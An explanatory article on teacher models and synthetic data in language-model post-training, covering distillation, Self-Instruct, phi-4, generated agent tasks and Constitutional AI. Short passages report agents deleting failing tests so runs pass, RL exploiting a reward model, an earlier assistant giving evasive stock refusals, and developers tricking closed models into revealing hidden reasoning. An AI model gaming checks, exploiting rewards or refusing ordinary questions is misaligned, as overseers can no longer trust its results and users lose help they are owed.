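# How AI developers use teacher models and synthetic data in post-training

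## What teacher-model data is and what counts as a loop

Post-training turns a raw language model, which can only continue a piece of text, into an assistant that answers questions, reasons through problems or operates software. The training data includes example answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and tasks whose solutions someone can check. The developers of the first assistants paid people to produce nearly all of this data. Other models now produce much of it, and their output is usually called synthetic data. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on post-training, defines synthetic data as any training data that another AI model at least partly generated. This definition covers an answer a model wrote from scratch, a human question a model reworded, and a pair of answers a model only scored. The model that supplies the text, scores or probabilities is the teacher,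 and the model that trains on them is the student. Lambert dates the shift to synthetic data to GPT-4 and comparable models, because earlier models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to write or supervise training data.

### The stages of training

The Olmo 3 models are a good example because the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published their data and intermediate versions along with the finished models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The table follows the version that reasons before it answers. A token is a word or part of one.

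| Stage | What the model does | Amount of data in Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicts the next token in web pages, code and scientific papers | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | Does the same on a smaller, selected mix heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Learns to reproduce example answers token by token | About 2.3 million examples |
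| Preference training | Learns to favour the better of two answers to a prompt | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Writes its own answers and receives a reward from a checker or a judge | Roughly 100,000 prompts |

Between mid-training and SFT the team also trained the model on long documents, for another 50 or 100 billion tokens depending on its size.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the word first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024, and lists large-scale synthetic data among the stage's uses. A measure of dependence on teachers that starts at SFT would miss the instruction data and reasoning traces (the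 step-by-step working a model writes before its answer) that Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put into mid-training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, treats the split between SFT and mid-training as unhelpful for identifying where teacher text enters training.

### Where a model can act on one prompt

A prompt such as "Write a Python function that finds the longest palindrome in a string" could come from a person, or from a model writing many variations on a few seed exercises. The Olmo 3 team drew the prompts for its own set of Python problems from four existing collections. Elsewhere in the SFT data, it used WildChat, a collection of real users' messages to ChatGPT, which accounts for 83,054 of the roughly 2.3 million examples for the smaller model.

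QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, then wrote up to 16 answers to each Python prompt, each with its reasoning trace. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote test cases, and the team ran each answer against them and kept the ones that passed. Generating many outputs and keeping only those that pass a check or score best is called rejection sampling. The check here is also partly synthetic because a model wrote the tests. Running the code is objective, but a correct function can fail if GPT-4.1 misunderstood the task.

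Preference training requires a label for which of two answers is better, and many developers ask a model to judge. Ettinger and colleagues instead took one answer from Qwen3 32B and another from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, and labelled the larger model's answer as better. They used pairs because further SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces made their model worse, while training on the same kind of traces paired with bad ones improved it. The amount of teacher text in a training set is therefore a poor guide to what the student gained from it.

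Throughout, the team filtered out answers with unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition, or mentions of other model developers. During RL the student writes the answers itself, but another model still scores its answers to open-ended chat prompts, for which no test exists.

People are still part of the process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones in SFT, except on the hardest reasoning problems. He writes that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people are still needed to establish the correct answers for benchmarks.

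### Two meanings of distillation

The word distillation covers two procedures, which differ in what the student gets to see.

The technical meaning comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their starting point was that a classifier's wrong answers carry information. A network that sees a picture of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the network generalises. So they trained a small network to match the large one's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. To make the tiny values count, they computed the probabilities at a raised temperature $T$:

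$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's raw score for option $i$, and a larger $T$ flattens the distribution. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a small one, trained alone, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they adjusted a single parameter, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although its only training information about 3s was the small probabilities the large network had assigned to 3 for images of other digits.

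In a language model the options are the tokens of the vocabulary, and the matching happens at every position in a text. If $q(k)$ is the teacher's probability for token $k$ and $p(k)$ the student's, the student minimises

$$-\sum_k q(k)\,\log p(k)$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives a 90% probability to "Canberra", 6% to "Sydney" and the remaining 4% to all other options (invented numbers). Under Hinton's method, the student receives all of these probabilities.

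The looser, everyday meaning is training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote. The student then sees only "Canberra". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this reduces the teacher's distribution to a single 1 on the token it produced, so the formula above becomes $-\log p(\text{Canberra})$, which is ordinary SFT. Kim and Rush (2016) introduced this form for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities over whole sentences, but summing over all possible sentences was intractable, so they used one high-probability sentence per input instead. That sentence held on average just 1.3% of the teacher's probability between German and English, yet their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea of learning from a teacher's generated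 data back to work by Bucilua and colleagues in 2006, nine years before soft targets were named.

This difference determines which teachers a developer can use. A company that sells access through an API (a programming interface that takes prompts and returns responses) provides text, which is all that SFT requires. Matching probabilities requires a value for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which in practice means having the teacher's weights. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore calls such methods impractical for proprietary teachers. They also require the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, because probabilities over different sets of tokens can't be matched directly. According to Lambert, this is partly why on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the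 teacher's probabilities are used to correct every token, works best within one laboratory's own family of models.

Even a teacher's text is now only partly available from closed APIs, which have stopped returning the reasoning traces that developers want for training reasoning models. Lambert says some developers try to trick the models into revealing the hidden reasoning, but more use open-weight teachers, whose full traces are visible to anyone who runs them.

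### When teaching becomes a loop

A teacher and a student form a loop only if a later model trains on the student's output. For example, Olmo 3 trains on answers that QwQ-32B generates. If no other model trains on Olmo 3's output, any errors in those answers are passed on only once and cannot compound.

A multi-generation loop is a sequence in which that happens: a model trained on model outputs itself produces training data for a later model. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, write it as a model $M_t$ that trains on data derived from the output of its predecessor $M_{t-1}$. "Loop" is a slightly misleading word, because nothing flows back into the first model. The step is what repeats. It can repeat in several settings:

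- A within-run loop connects successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one model during its own training. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of sampling, filtering and training, with the best models from one round seeding the next.
- A successor loop runs from a developer's earlier model to its next one. The line between this and a within-run loop can blur. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built R1-Zero by RL alone and used it to seed the reasoning of R1, so R1-Zero is either a predecessor of R1 or a stage in making it.
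- A cross-developer chain carries data from one developer's model to another's. DeepSeek R1 wrote the answers to Olmo 3's chat and safety prompts. R1 had already gone through a round of SFT on filtered samples from its own training run, which puts the reasoning version of Olmo 3 at least two hand-overs down the line.
- Model text can also return through the web. People publish it, crawlers collect it, and the next models pretrain on it without anyone having picked a teacher. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) argues that mixing among thousands of models is the norm here, whereas the formal analyses assume a single line in which A teaches B and B teaches C.

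*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes such cases in one notation, where the weight $w_{ij}$ is how heavily model $i$ trains on the output of model $j$. A model that retrains only on its own output has $w_{ii}=1$ and $w_{ij}=0$ for every other model $j$. Most existing theory and experiments cover this case, which is rare in commercial training.

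### Three questions for any pipeline

Whether a loop does harm depends on which model generated the data, who or what selected it, and what fresh human data or outside checks developers added along the way.

Training each model on the previous model's outputs can erode rare behaviour, such as an unusual proof strategy, a minority dialect, or a fact that few documents mention. Suppose a model does something valid but uncommon once in 10,000 responses, and a developer samples 10,000 responses to train the next model. The chance that the sample contains no instance of it is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the student gets no example of the behaviour and will probably produce it less often, which makes the next sample more likely to miss it too. If this continues far enough, the result is model collapse, a progressive loss of variety and accuracy that starts with the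 rare cases.

If the same model generates the data in every round, its gaps recur each time, while a different teacher may fill them. The sampling method also matters, because taking only the most probable output, as Kim and Rush did, discards everything uncommon in one step.

Selection can preserve variety or reduce it. A unit test keeps any function that runs correctly, however odd, while a filter that rewards resemblance to a reference set tends to discard samples that differ from it. Qiao and colleagues study this second kind of filter in a simplified setting, where the data follow a bell curve and each generation adds its samples to a pool that still contains the original real data. They prove that variety settles at a stable level without selection, but shrinks towards zero when the filter keeps the samples closest to a fixed target, even though the real data stay in the pool. Real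 corpora don't follow a bell curve and real filters change over time, so the theorem shows how variety can be lost but not how much would be lost in practice.

The theory is most encouraging about fresh input. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reviews earlier proofs and finds that models collapse wherever they train on synthetic data alone, but that keeping the full original dataset makes collapse avoidable in at least one case, simple linear models. Lambert calls collapse an outdated worry because developers mix in human data, use several teachers, remove duplicates and filter heavily. Most of these reasons hold up, but heavy filtering is doubtful because it can protect or destroy variety, depending on what the filter compares the samples with.

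The palindrome prompt shows how the answers can differ within one pipeline. QwQ-32B generated the solutions, tests written by GPT-4.1 and a set of text filters selected them, and running the code was the outside check. A solution with an unusual algorithm is kept if it passes the tests, but one with unusual reasoning may not be, because Ettinger and colleagues also removed traces with too many Chinese characters, whether or not the final code was right.

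### The kinds of evidence

Published post-training recipes name the teacher models, but they come mostly from open-weight developers and include only what those developers chose to disclose. Researchers can combine several of these reports to trace a lineage of models. The lineage shows that text from one model was used to train the next, but not how much of the first model's behaviour carried over. Closed developers disclose far less, and outsiders can rarely check what they say.

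API traffic records show what a rival requested, but not how it used the result. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in a pipeline shaped like RL. Lambert replies that there were few samples, probably used to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment. A model's output can also suggest which teacher was used, as when Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to SFT on Claude's text. The absence of such traces proves little. Olmo 3's filters deleted mentions of other developers, and a developer that wanted to hide its teacher could do the same.

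Controlled experiments are the only evidence here that isolates a cause. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compares two lines of models with the same starting point and the same amount of training. Models in one line train on their predecessor's text and models in the other on fresh real text, so any gap between the lines comes from the data. But these experiments don't closely resemble how developers train models in practice. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), five generations of models, beginning with the small and long-outdated GPT-2, learned only from the medical reports their predecessors wrote. Their training included none of the tests, mixed teachers or human prompts that went into Olmo 3.

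## Published recipes: instruction data, synthetic textbooks and generated tasks

Developers' own accounts give the most detail about how models write training data. The earliest accounts cover instruction data, which pairs requests with example responses for SFT. Microsoft later had models write textbooks for pretraining, and several developers have recently used models to build whole tasks for agents.

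### Instructions from 175 seeds

In 2022 people still wrote most instruction data. It was costly, and it leaned towards the standard exercises of academic language research. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write it instead. GPT-3 was a raw OpenAI model with no training in following instructions, and it served as both teacher and student. The method had four steps:

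1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with one worked example.
2. A program drew eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two from GPT-3's earlier output, and set them out as a numbered list. GPT-3 continued the list with new instructions.
3. GPT-3 wrote an input for each instruction that needed one, and then an answer. For classification tasks it chose the answer first and wrote an input to match, because otherwise it favoured one label. For the task of detecting grammar errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
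4. A filter admitted a new instruction to the pool only if it scored below 0.7 against every instruction already there on ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how far two texts share the same words in the same order. Other filters removed duplicate examples, answers that repeated the input, and instructions that mentioned images or graphs.

The program repeated these steps until it had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples. Generating them cost about $600, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on them cost another $338.

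One of the researchers then checked 200 examples by hand. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the answer was acceptable in only 58%, and 54% had no faults. Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9 on a test of 119 unfamiliar tasks. The most comparable version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8.

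Data this faulty could work because raw GPT-3's main problems were that it produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. An example with a wrong answer can still teach a model to attempt the task and then stop. Correct answers did matter, though. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite all the answers, the GPT-3 they trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings. Adding more of the original data beyond about 16,000 instructions helped little.

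Self-Instruct adds GPT-3's instructions to a pool and uses them to prompt GPT-3 for more. GPT-3 itself doesn't change while the pool grows, and a copy of it is fine-tuned once on the resulting data. Wang and colleagues expected the gains to favour tasks that were already common in the pretraining data, which would leave the model weak on unusual requests. The overlap filter can't correct for this because it removes near-copies but doesn't add the kinds of request that GPT-3 never generates.

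Three months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used the same 175 seeds with a better teacher. The researchers spent less than $500 generating 52,000 examples with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that could already follow instructions. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion parameters) in three hours for less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the teacher's 89 times.

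This near-tie comes from a small set of single-turn requests, such as writing an email, and it doesn't show that the student matched its teacher's factual accuracy. Alpaca wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, for instance. It also learned from its teacher to give shorter answers than ChatGPT. Taori and colleagues restricted the model to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to build competing models.

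### Textbooks for a language model

Self-Instruct and Alpaca produced post-training data, while Microsoft's phi series also used model-written text in pretraining. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that ordinary code from the web teaches programming badly, because much of it depends on files the model isn't given or merely sets parameters and configures buttons. The researchers wanted text that resembled a good textbook, so they had GPT-3.5 write just under a billion tokens of it.

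A synthetic textbook in this sense is explanatory prose with worked code. One passage defines a singular matrix as one with a determinant of zero, then gives a short Python function that tests for it. Repeating a simple request for a textbook thousands of times would have produced the same few lessons with small changes, so the team varied the topic and the intended reader between requests. For a second dataset, of exercises with solutions, they varied the names of the functions GPT-3.5 had to write. They took the idea from TinyStories, an earlier project whose prompts gave random words that each story had to use.

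Most of the pretraining data for the resulting model, phi-1, was human-written code, about 6 billion tokens of it. To select this code, GPT-4 rated roughly 100,000 samples for their value to a beginner, and a small classifier trained on those ratings filtered the rest. In tests with a smaller model, this filter raised the score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 12.2% to 17.7%. Adding the synthetic textbooks raised it to 20.1%, a smaller gain than the one from filtering.

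The exercises were used in post-training. Fine-tuning on about 180 million tokens of them raised phi-1's HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%. The exercises have the same format as the test, a description of a function that the model must complete, so practice with the format may explain part of the gain. Because of this concern, Gunasekar and colleagues removed exercises that resembled the test problems and ran other evaluations.

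The next model, phi-1.5, relied far more on synthetic text. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that the team added roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material about science, daily life and common sense, seeded with 20,000 selected topics. The only non-synthetic data was the 6 billion tokens of filtered code from phi-1, so models wrote roughly 78% of the total.

### Seeding from real text

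Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024) mostly started from real passages when they generated synthetic data for phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters. A list of topics would have varied the subject but supplied no facts. They built 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own seeds and sequence of prompts. Together, the datasets contained about 400 billion tokens.

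For one type of synthetic data, the team selected educational web pages, books and code, split them into passages, and scored each passage for factual content and reasoning. A model then rewrote the best passages as exercises or discussions, criticised its own drafts and revised them. For another type, a model read existing code and wrote an instruction that might have produced it. The model then regenerated the code from that instruction, and the team kept only the instruction-code pairs where the new code closely matched the original.

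To filter the questions it had collected, the team had a model answer each one several times. The team dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if they were entirely inconsistent, because it was too hard or unclear. For the remaining questions, the team treated the most common answer as correct. This removes occasional slips, but an error that the model makes most of the time is recorded as the correct answer.

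Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring rewritten text to the original. A person's solution to a mathematics problem may open with the final answer, which the model would have to predict before seeing any working, whereas a model's text puts the steps in an order that a model can follow. And a model that has seen a fact only in forum posts may not bring it up in a chat, because a chat looks nothing like a forum. But minor errors in a seed text badly damaged the documents derived from it.

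Developers still disagree about how much of the seed text should remain in the output. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes a method in which a model such as Mistral-7B writes a textbook chapter around keywords drawn at random from web pages, so nearly every statement in the chapter comes from the generator. *FineInstructions* (2026) instead produces instruction data at pretraining scale from near-exact excerpts, and the generator mainly changes the format. This limits invented facts, though the choice of excerpts may still introduce bias.

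The phi-4 team also tested how far synthetic text could replace web text. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When direct rewrites of web pages made up half the data, the TriviaQA gap shrank to 7.7 points. The team therefore kept ordinary web text in phi-4's pretraining, even though mixes with more synthetic data did slightly better on average in short trial runs.

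### The share depends on what is counted

Phi-4's pretraining ran for about 10 trillion tokens. Synthetic data made up 40% of them, web text rewritten by models 15%, ordinary web text 15%, code 20%, and acquired sources such as academic papers and books 10%. Models also wrote some of the code, so model-written text made up more than 55% of the total.

Model-written text makes up a much smaller share of the unique text, because the model saw each synthetic document almost 14 times on average and each ordinary web page about once. Synthetic data and web rewrites supplied 580 billion of the roughly 3.3 trillion unique tokens in the mix, or about 18%. The share of training shows how much of the training effort went into model-written text, while the share of unique tokens is a better guide to how much variety that text contributed.

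The table separates the stages.

| Model and stage | Total data | What models wrote |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 pretraining | About 7 billion unique tokens | Under 1 billion tokens |
| phi-1 fine-tuning | About 180 million tokens | All of it |
| phi-4 pretraining | About 10 trillion tokens, counting repeats | 55%, plus part of the code |
| phi-4 SFT | About 8 billion tokens | The responses and some prompts |
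| phi-4 preference training | About 1.1 million pairs | The responses; GPT-4o also labelled about 850,000 pairs |
| Phi-4-reasoning SFT | Over 1.4 million examples | All the responses and some prompts |

The last row gives the clearest recent figure for fine-tuning. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, fine-tuned phi-4 on responses that were 100% synthetic, all generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. The synthetic share of the prompts was lower, because many came from websites, existing datasets and licensed collections, and the team added others written by models. A further version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, was trained with RL on about 6,000 mathematics problems, for which the model generated its own answers.

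Their example of a rewritten prompt shows how rewriting can introduce errors. The original problem gives a triangle ABC, with a point on side AB and another on side BC, and states that two pairs of smaller triangles have equal perimeters. The reader must prove that ABC is isosceles. In the synthetic version, AB is 13, BC is 10, and the reader must find the length of AC, which is easier to check automatically. But the original conditions force AB and BC to be equal, so no triangle with those sides can satisfy them. An automatic check that compares a student's answer with the stored one wouldn't detect that the question has no solution.

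### Where phi-4 beat its teacher

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues describe GPT-4o as phi-4's teacher and report that phi-4 outscored it on two of the 13 benchmarks in their main comparison. Phi-4 scored 56.1 to GPT-4o's 50.6 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o led on the other 11, including by 84.8 to 63.0 on following precise instructions and by 39.4 to 3.0 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Part of the SimpleQA gap was deliberate, because the team had trained phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer.

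The "Phi-4 Technical Report" presents the model's two wins over its teacher as evidence that its methods go beyond distillation. A student that only copies its teacher's answers has no obvious way to become more accurate than the teacher, but phi-4's training also used information from outside the teacher. Majority voting removed some of the teacher's errors, code had to pass tests, and one stage of preference training used known answers directly.

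That stage looked for the individual tokens on which a solution turns. For a partial solution $t_1,\dots,t_i$, the team had a model complete it many times and counted how often the result was correct. The effect of token $t_i$ is the change in that success rate:

$$\Delta_i = p(\text{success}\mid t_1,\dots,t_i) - p(\text{success}\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

When the change was large, they called the token pivotal and made a training pair from it. Both examples in the pair began with the same partial solution, but one continued with a token that raised the chance of success and the other with a token that lowered it. The worse token often wasn't a mistake. In one case, the model could either cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator in turn. Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied.

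The stage-by-stage scores partly support the explanation. After SFT, phi-4 scored 47.3 on GPQA, below its teacher, GPT-4o. Training on pivotal tokens raised this to 53.6, and a second round, in which GPT-4o judged whole answers, raised it to 56.1. But with the second round alone, phi-4 reached 52.4, so it didn't need the pivotal-token training to pass GPT-4o. On MATH, phi-4 was already ahead after SFT, at 77.1, so that lead must come from the earlier data or the base model.

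Leaked test questions probably don't explain the mathematics result, because phi-4 also did well on competition tests that were released after the team had collected its data. The GPQA result is less certain, because the version the team used has only 198 questions and the lead amounts to about 11 of them. A student model can surpass its teacher in subjects where answers can be checked, but phi-4's results show no sign of this for general knowledge.

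### Generating whole tasks for agents

An agent is a model that completes a job over many steps by using software, for example by searching a booking system and changing a reservation. Besides prompts and answers, training one requires tools for it to call, data for the tools to return, sometimes a user for it to talk to, and a way to check the outcome. Recent pipelines use models to provide all of these.

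*K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers a different model family from Moonshot's Kimi K2, describes how the models' developers generated tasks that require tools. They collected tools from a public directory of MCP servers (programs that offer tools to a model through a shared protocol) and discarded every server that an agent couldn't reach or whose tools didn't return real data. They then generated requests based on O\*NET, a US database of occupations. Each request had to include every name, date and ID the agent would need. It also had to be impossible for the agent to answer without the tools, but it couldn't name them.

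A language model then simulates the servers' tools during data generation, because live servers limit how often they can be called and often fail. The model uses the tool's documentation and the history of the exchange to generate a plausible result. Before replying, it checks that the call has all the required arguments, that the agent hasn't made any up, and that each has the right type. In longer exchanges, another model plays the user and receives only the agent's final replies.

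In an invented example, an agent has to move booking QX41 from 3 May to 5 May. The check catches the error if the agent leaves out the booking number, but the simulated airline may well confirm a flight that doesn't exist. The student therefore learns how to form calls and order them sensibly, but has less chance to learn how real systems fail. The K2-Horizon team uses the resulting records in mid-training.

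*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar method, with generated tools and a simulated user who changes and adds to the request during the conversation. Training on these simulations alone, without RL, gave a score of 60 on Tau²-Bench, which tests customer service agents. This is evidence that simulated practice carries over to new tasks, but Tau²-Bench also uses a simulated user, so the score is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle real customers. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) uses no predefined tools and derives multi-turn tool use directly from ordinary text.

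Other developers run the actual software. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers office work in fields such as finance and health care. An authoring agent starts from a seed document and builds a complete task folder inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The folder holds an instruction written as if by a manager, two to five reference documents, model solutions, a weighted marking scheme and a copy of the software environment. The seed document must remain byte-for-byte unchanged.

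The agent in training then works on real files with real applications. A judge model grades the result in a separate sandbox that the agent can't access. The judge opens the files, checks the calculations and sources, and applies the marking scheme. The developers discard tasks that fail checks for quality, difficulty or integrity. Using real applications makes it possible to verify whether a spreadsheet opens and its sums are right, but judging whether it is a good spreadsheet still depends on a scheme that one model wrote and another applies.

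A passing result can also be misleading, since a coding agent might delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) therefore reviews the whole run as well as the pass-or-fail result, and discards runs that passed but involved cheating or poor work. Its coding tasks come from real GitHub repositories, and the developers create more by inserting faults into environments that already work. Their own model drives the construction of these environments, so it would influence any later version trained in them through the choice of problems, even if it wrote none of the answers.

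*OpenForgeRL* (2026) tests each generated task from start to finish before adding it to the dataset. The tasks can then be used both for distillation, where a stronger model's recorded attempts become SFT data, and for RL, where the student learns from its own attempts. In *Agent-R²* (2026), the developers build tasks around real public files from the web, and the stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, solves them in the sandbox.

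### What developers leave out

A published recipe is strong evidence for what it discloses, but much weaker evidence about anything it leaves out. Microsoft had no reason to invent its dependence on o3-mini, and experiments such as the synthetic-only 13-billion-parameter model provide information that no outsider could get from phi-4 itself. But Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of how they generated phi-1's data "for proprietary reasons". The phi-4 team reports 50 dataset types but doesn't say which model wrote each one, so readers can't work out how much of the text came from GPT-4o. The team also gives the amount of synthetic data as about 400 billion tokens in one place and, counting rewrites, 580 billion unique tokens in another, without reconciling the two figures.

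Publishing the data would settle many of these questions, but developers differ in how much they release. Taori and colleagues released all 52,000 Alpaca examples. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents on synthetic tasks with simulated tools, comes with the dataset, the prompts that produced it and the training code. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) provides the model's weights and fine-tuning code, and promises part of the training data later.

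The hardest thing to learn from a recipe is how many errors remain after filtering. A developer can truthfully report that it checked its data for quality and still train on many bad examples. Wang and colleagues checked examples that had passed their own filters and found that 46% had at least one fault.

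## Published recipes: AI feedback and self-critique

Developers also use models to judge answers, in place of human ratings, in preference training and RL. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and RL trains the assistant to write answers that score well. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons, and the other steps can stay the same. Lambert calls Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for RLHF.

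### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, often gave stock refusals to controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a model, without any human labels for harm, to refuse harmful requests and explain why. They replaced those labels with a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary English. Each phase of training used 16 principles, which the researchers acknowledge they chose in an ad hoc way.

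The first phase started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it complied with most harmful requests. One of the paper's examples is a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The helpful model agrees and recommends an app for the job.
2. A pre-written instruction asks the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model replies that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
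3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The model now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
4. The program repeats the critique and the rewrite with principles drawn at random, until it has four revisions for each prompt.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the original request paired with the revised answers. They leave out the first answer, the critiques and the principles, so the new model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

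Many of the model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Large models produced revisions that were about as harmless when the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a rewrite directly. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. For the wifi request, it might write a one-line refusal and a fuller one that gives a reason and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password (both answers are invented here). A feedback model, usually one with only pretraining, receives the conversation, both answers and a principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers then measure the probability that the feedback model assigns to each answer.

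If it gives 30% to the short refusal and 70% to the fuller one, those probabilities become the label. The reward model gives the answers scores $r_{\text{short}}$ and $r_{\text{full}}$, and training minimises

$$-\left[0.3\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{short}}-r_{\text{full}})+0.7\,\log\sigma(r_{\text{full}}-r_{\text{short}})\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss is lowest when the fuller refusal scores about 0.85 higher, since $\sigma(0.85)\approx 0.7$. With a label of 100%, the loss would have no minimum, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with graded labels than with all-or-nothing ones. When they let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%, so they clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without this limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme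 responses.

People still supplied a good deal of the data:

| Data | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Prompts asking for ordinary help | 135,296 | None |
| Extra prompts for the RL stage | None | 965,442 |
| Labels for which answer is more helpful | 135,296 | None |
| Labels for which answer is less harmful | None | 182,831 |

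Models therefore wrote about 86% of the prompts in the RL stage, but people made every judgment of helpfulness. People had also provided the labels used to train the helpful starting model.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than the one trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the new method, because the human labels were collected when crowdworkers rewarded evasion, while for the final ratings they were instructed to prefer answers that engaged with the question. The experiment shows that written principles can replace human labels for harm, but not that AI labels are better than human labels collected under the new instructions.

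With too much RL, the assistant became harsh towards users or added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative prompts. The reward model had presumably learned to associate warmth with harmless answers, and RL then exploited that association. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. According to Lambert, Anthropic has since changed its methods substantially, though it still trains with a constitution.

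### Scoring answers from many models

Constitutional AI compared answers from a single model. Developers of open-weight models soon wanted preference data that covered a wider range of quality and style. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and collected answers to each from four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to weaker open models such as Alpaca. The pool included several sizes of model from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise a reward model could have learned to recognise style instead of quality.

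GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores, and any two answers with different averages could form a pair. The final dataset has about 340,000 pairs.

GPT-4 graded the answers and was also one of the 17 models that wrote them. If every model was equally likely to be chosen, GPT-4 graded its own answer against three others for nearly a quarter of the instructions.

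To test GPT-4 as a judge, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, slightly more often than any two students agreed with each other. Random choice would give 33% agreement, because ties counted as a third option.

GPT-4 was less reliable as a judge on particular kinds of prompt. The researchers used their data to train an assistant by RL and then compared it with rival models. On the 266 pairs where at least two students agreed, the students gave the assistant an average win rate of 64.3% and GPT-4 gave it 67.3%. These averages are close only because larger errors cancelled out. GPT-4 gave the assistant a win rate of 61.0% on one set of test prompts, where the students gave it 46.3%, and 57.1% on another, where the students gave it 68.1%.

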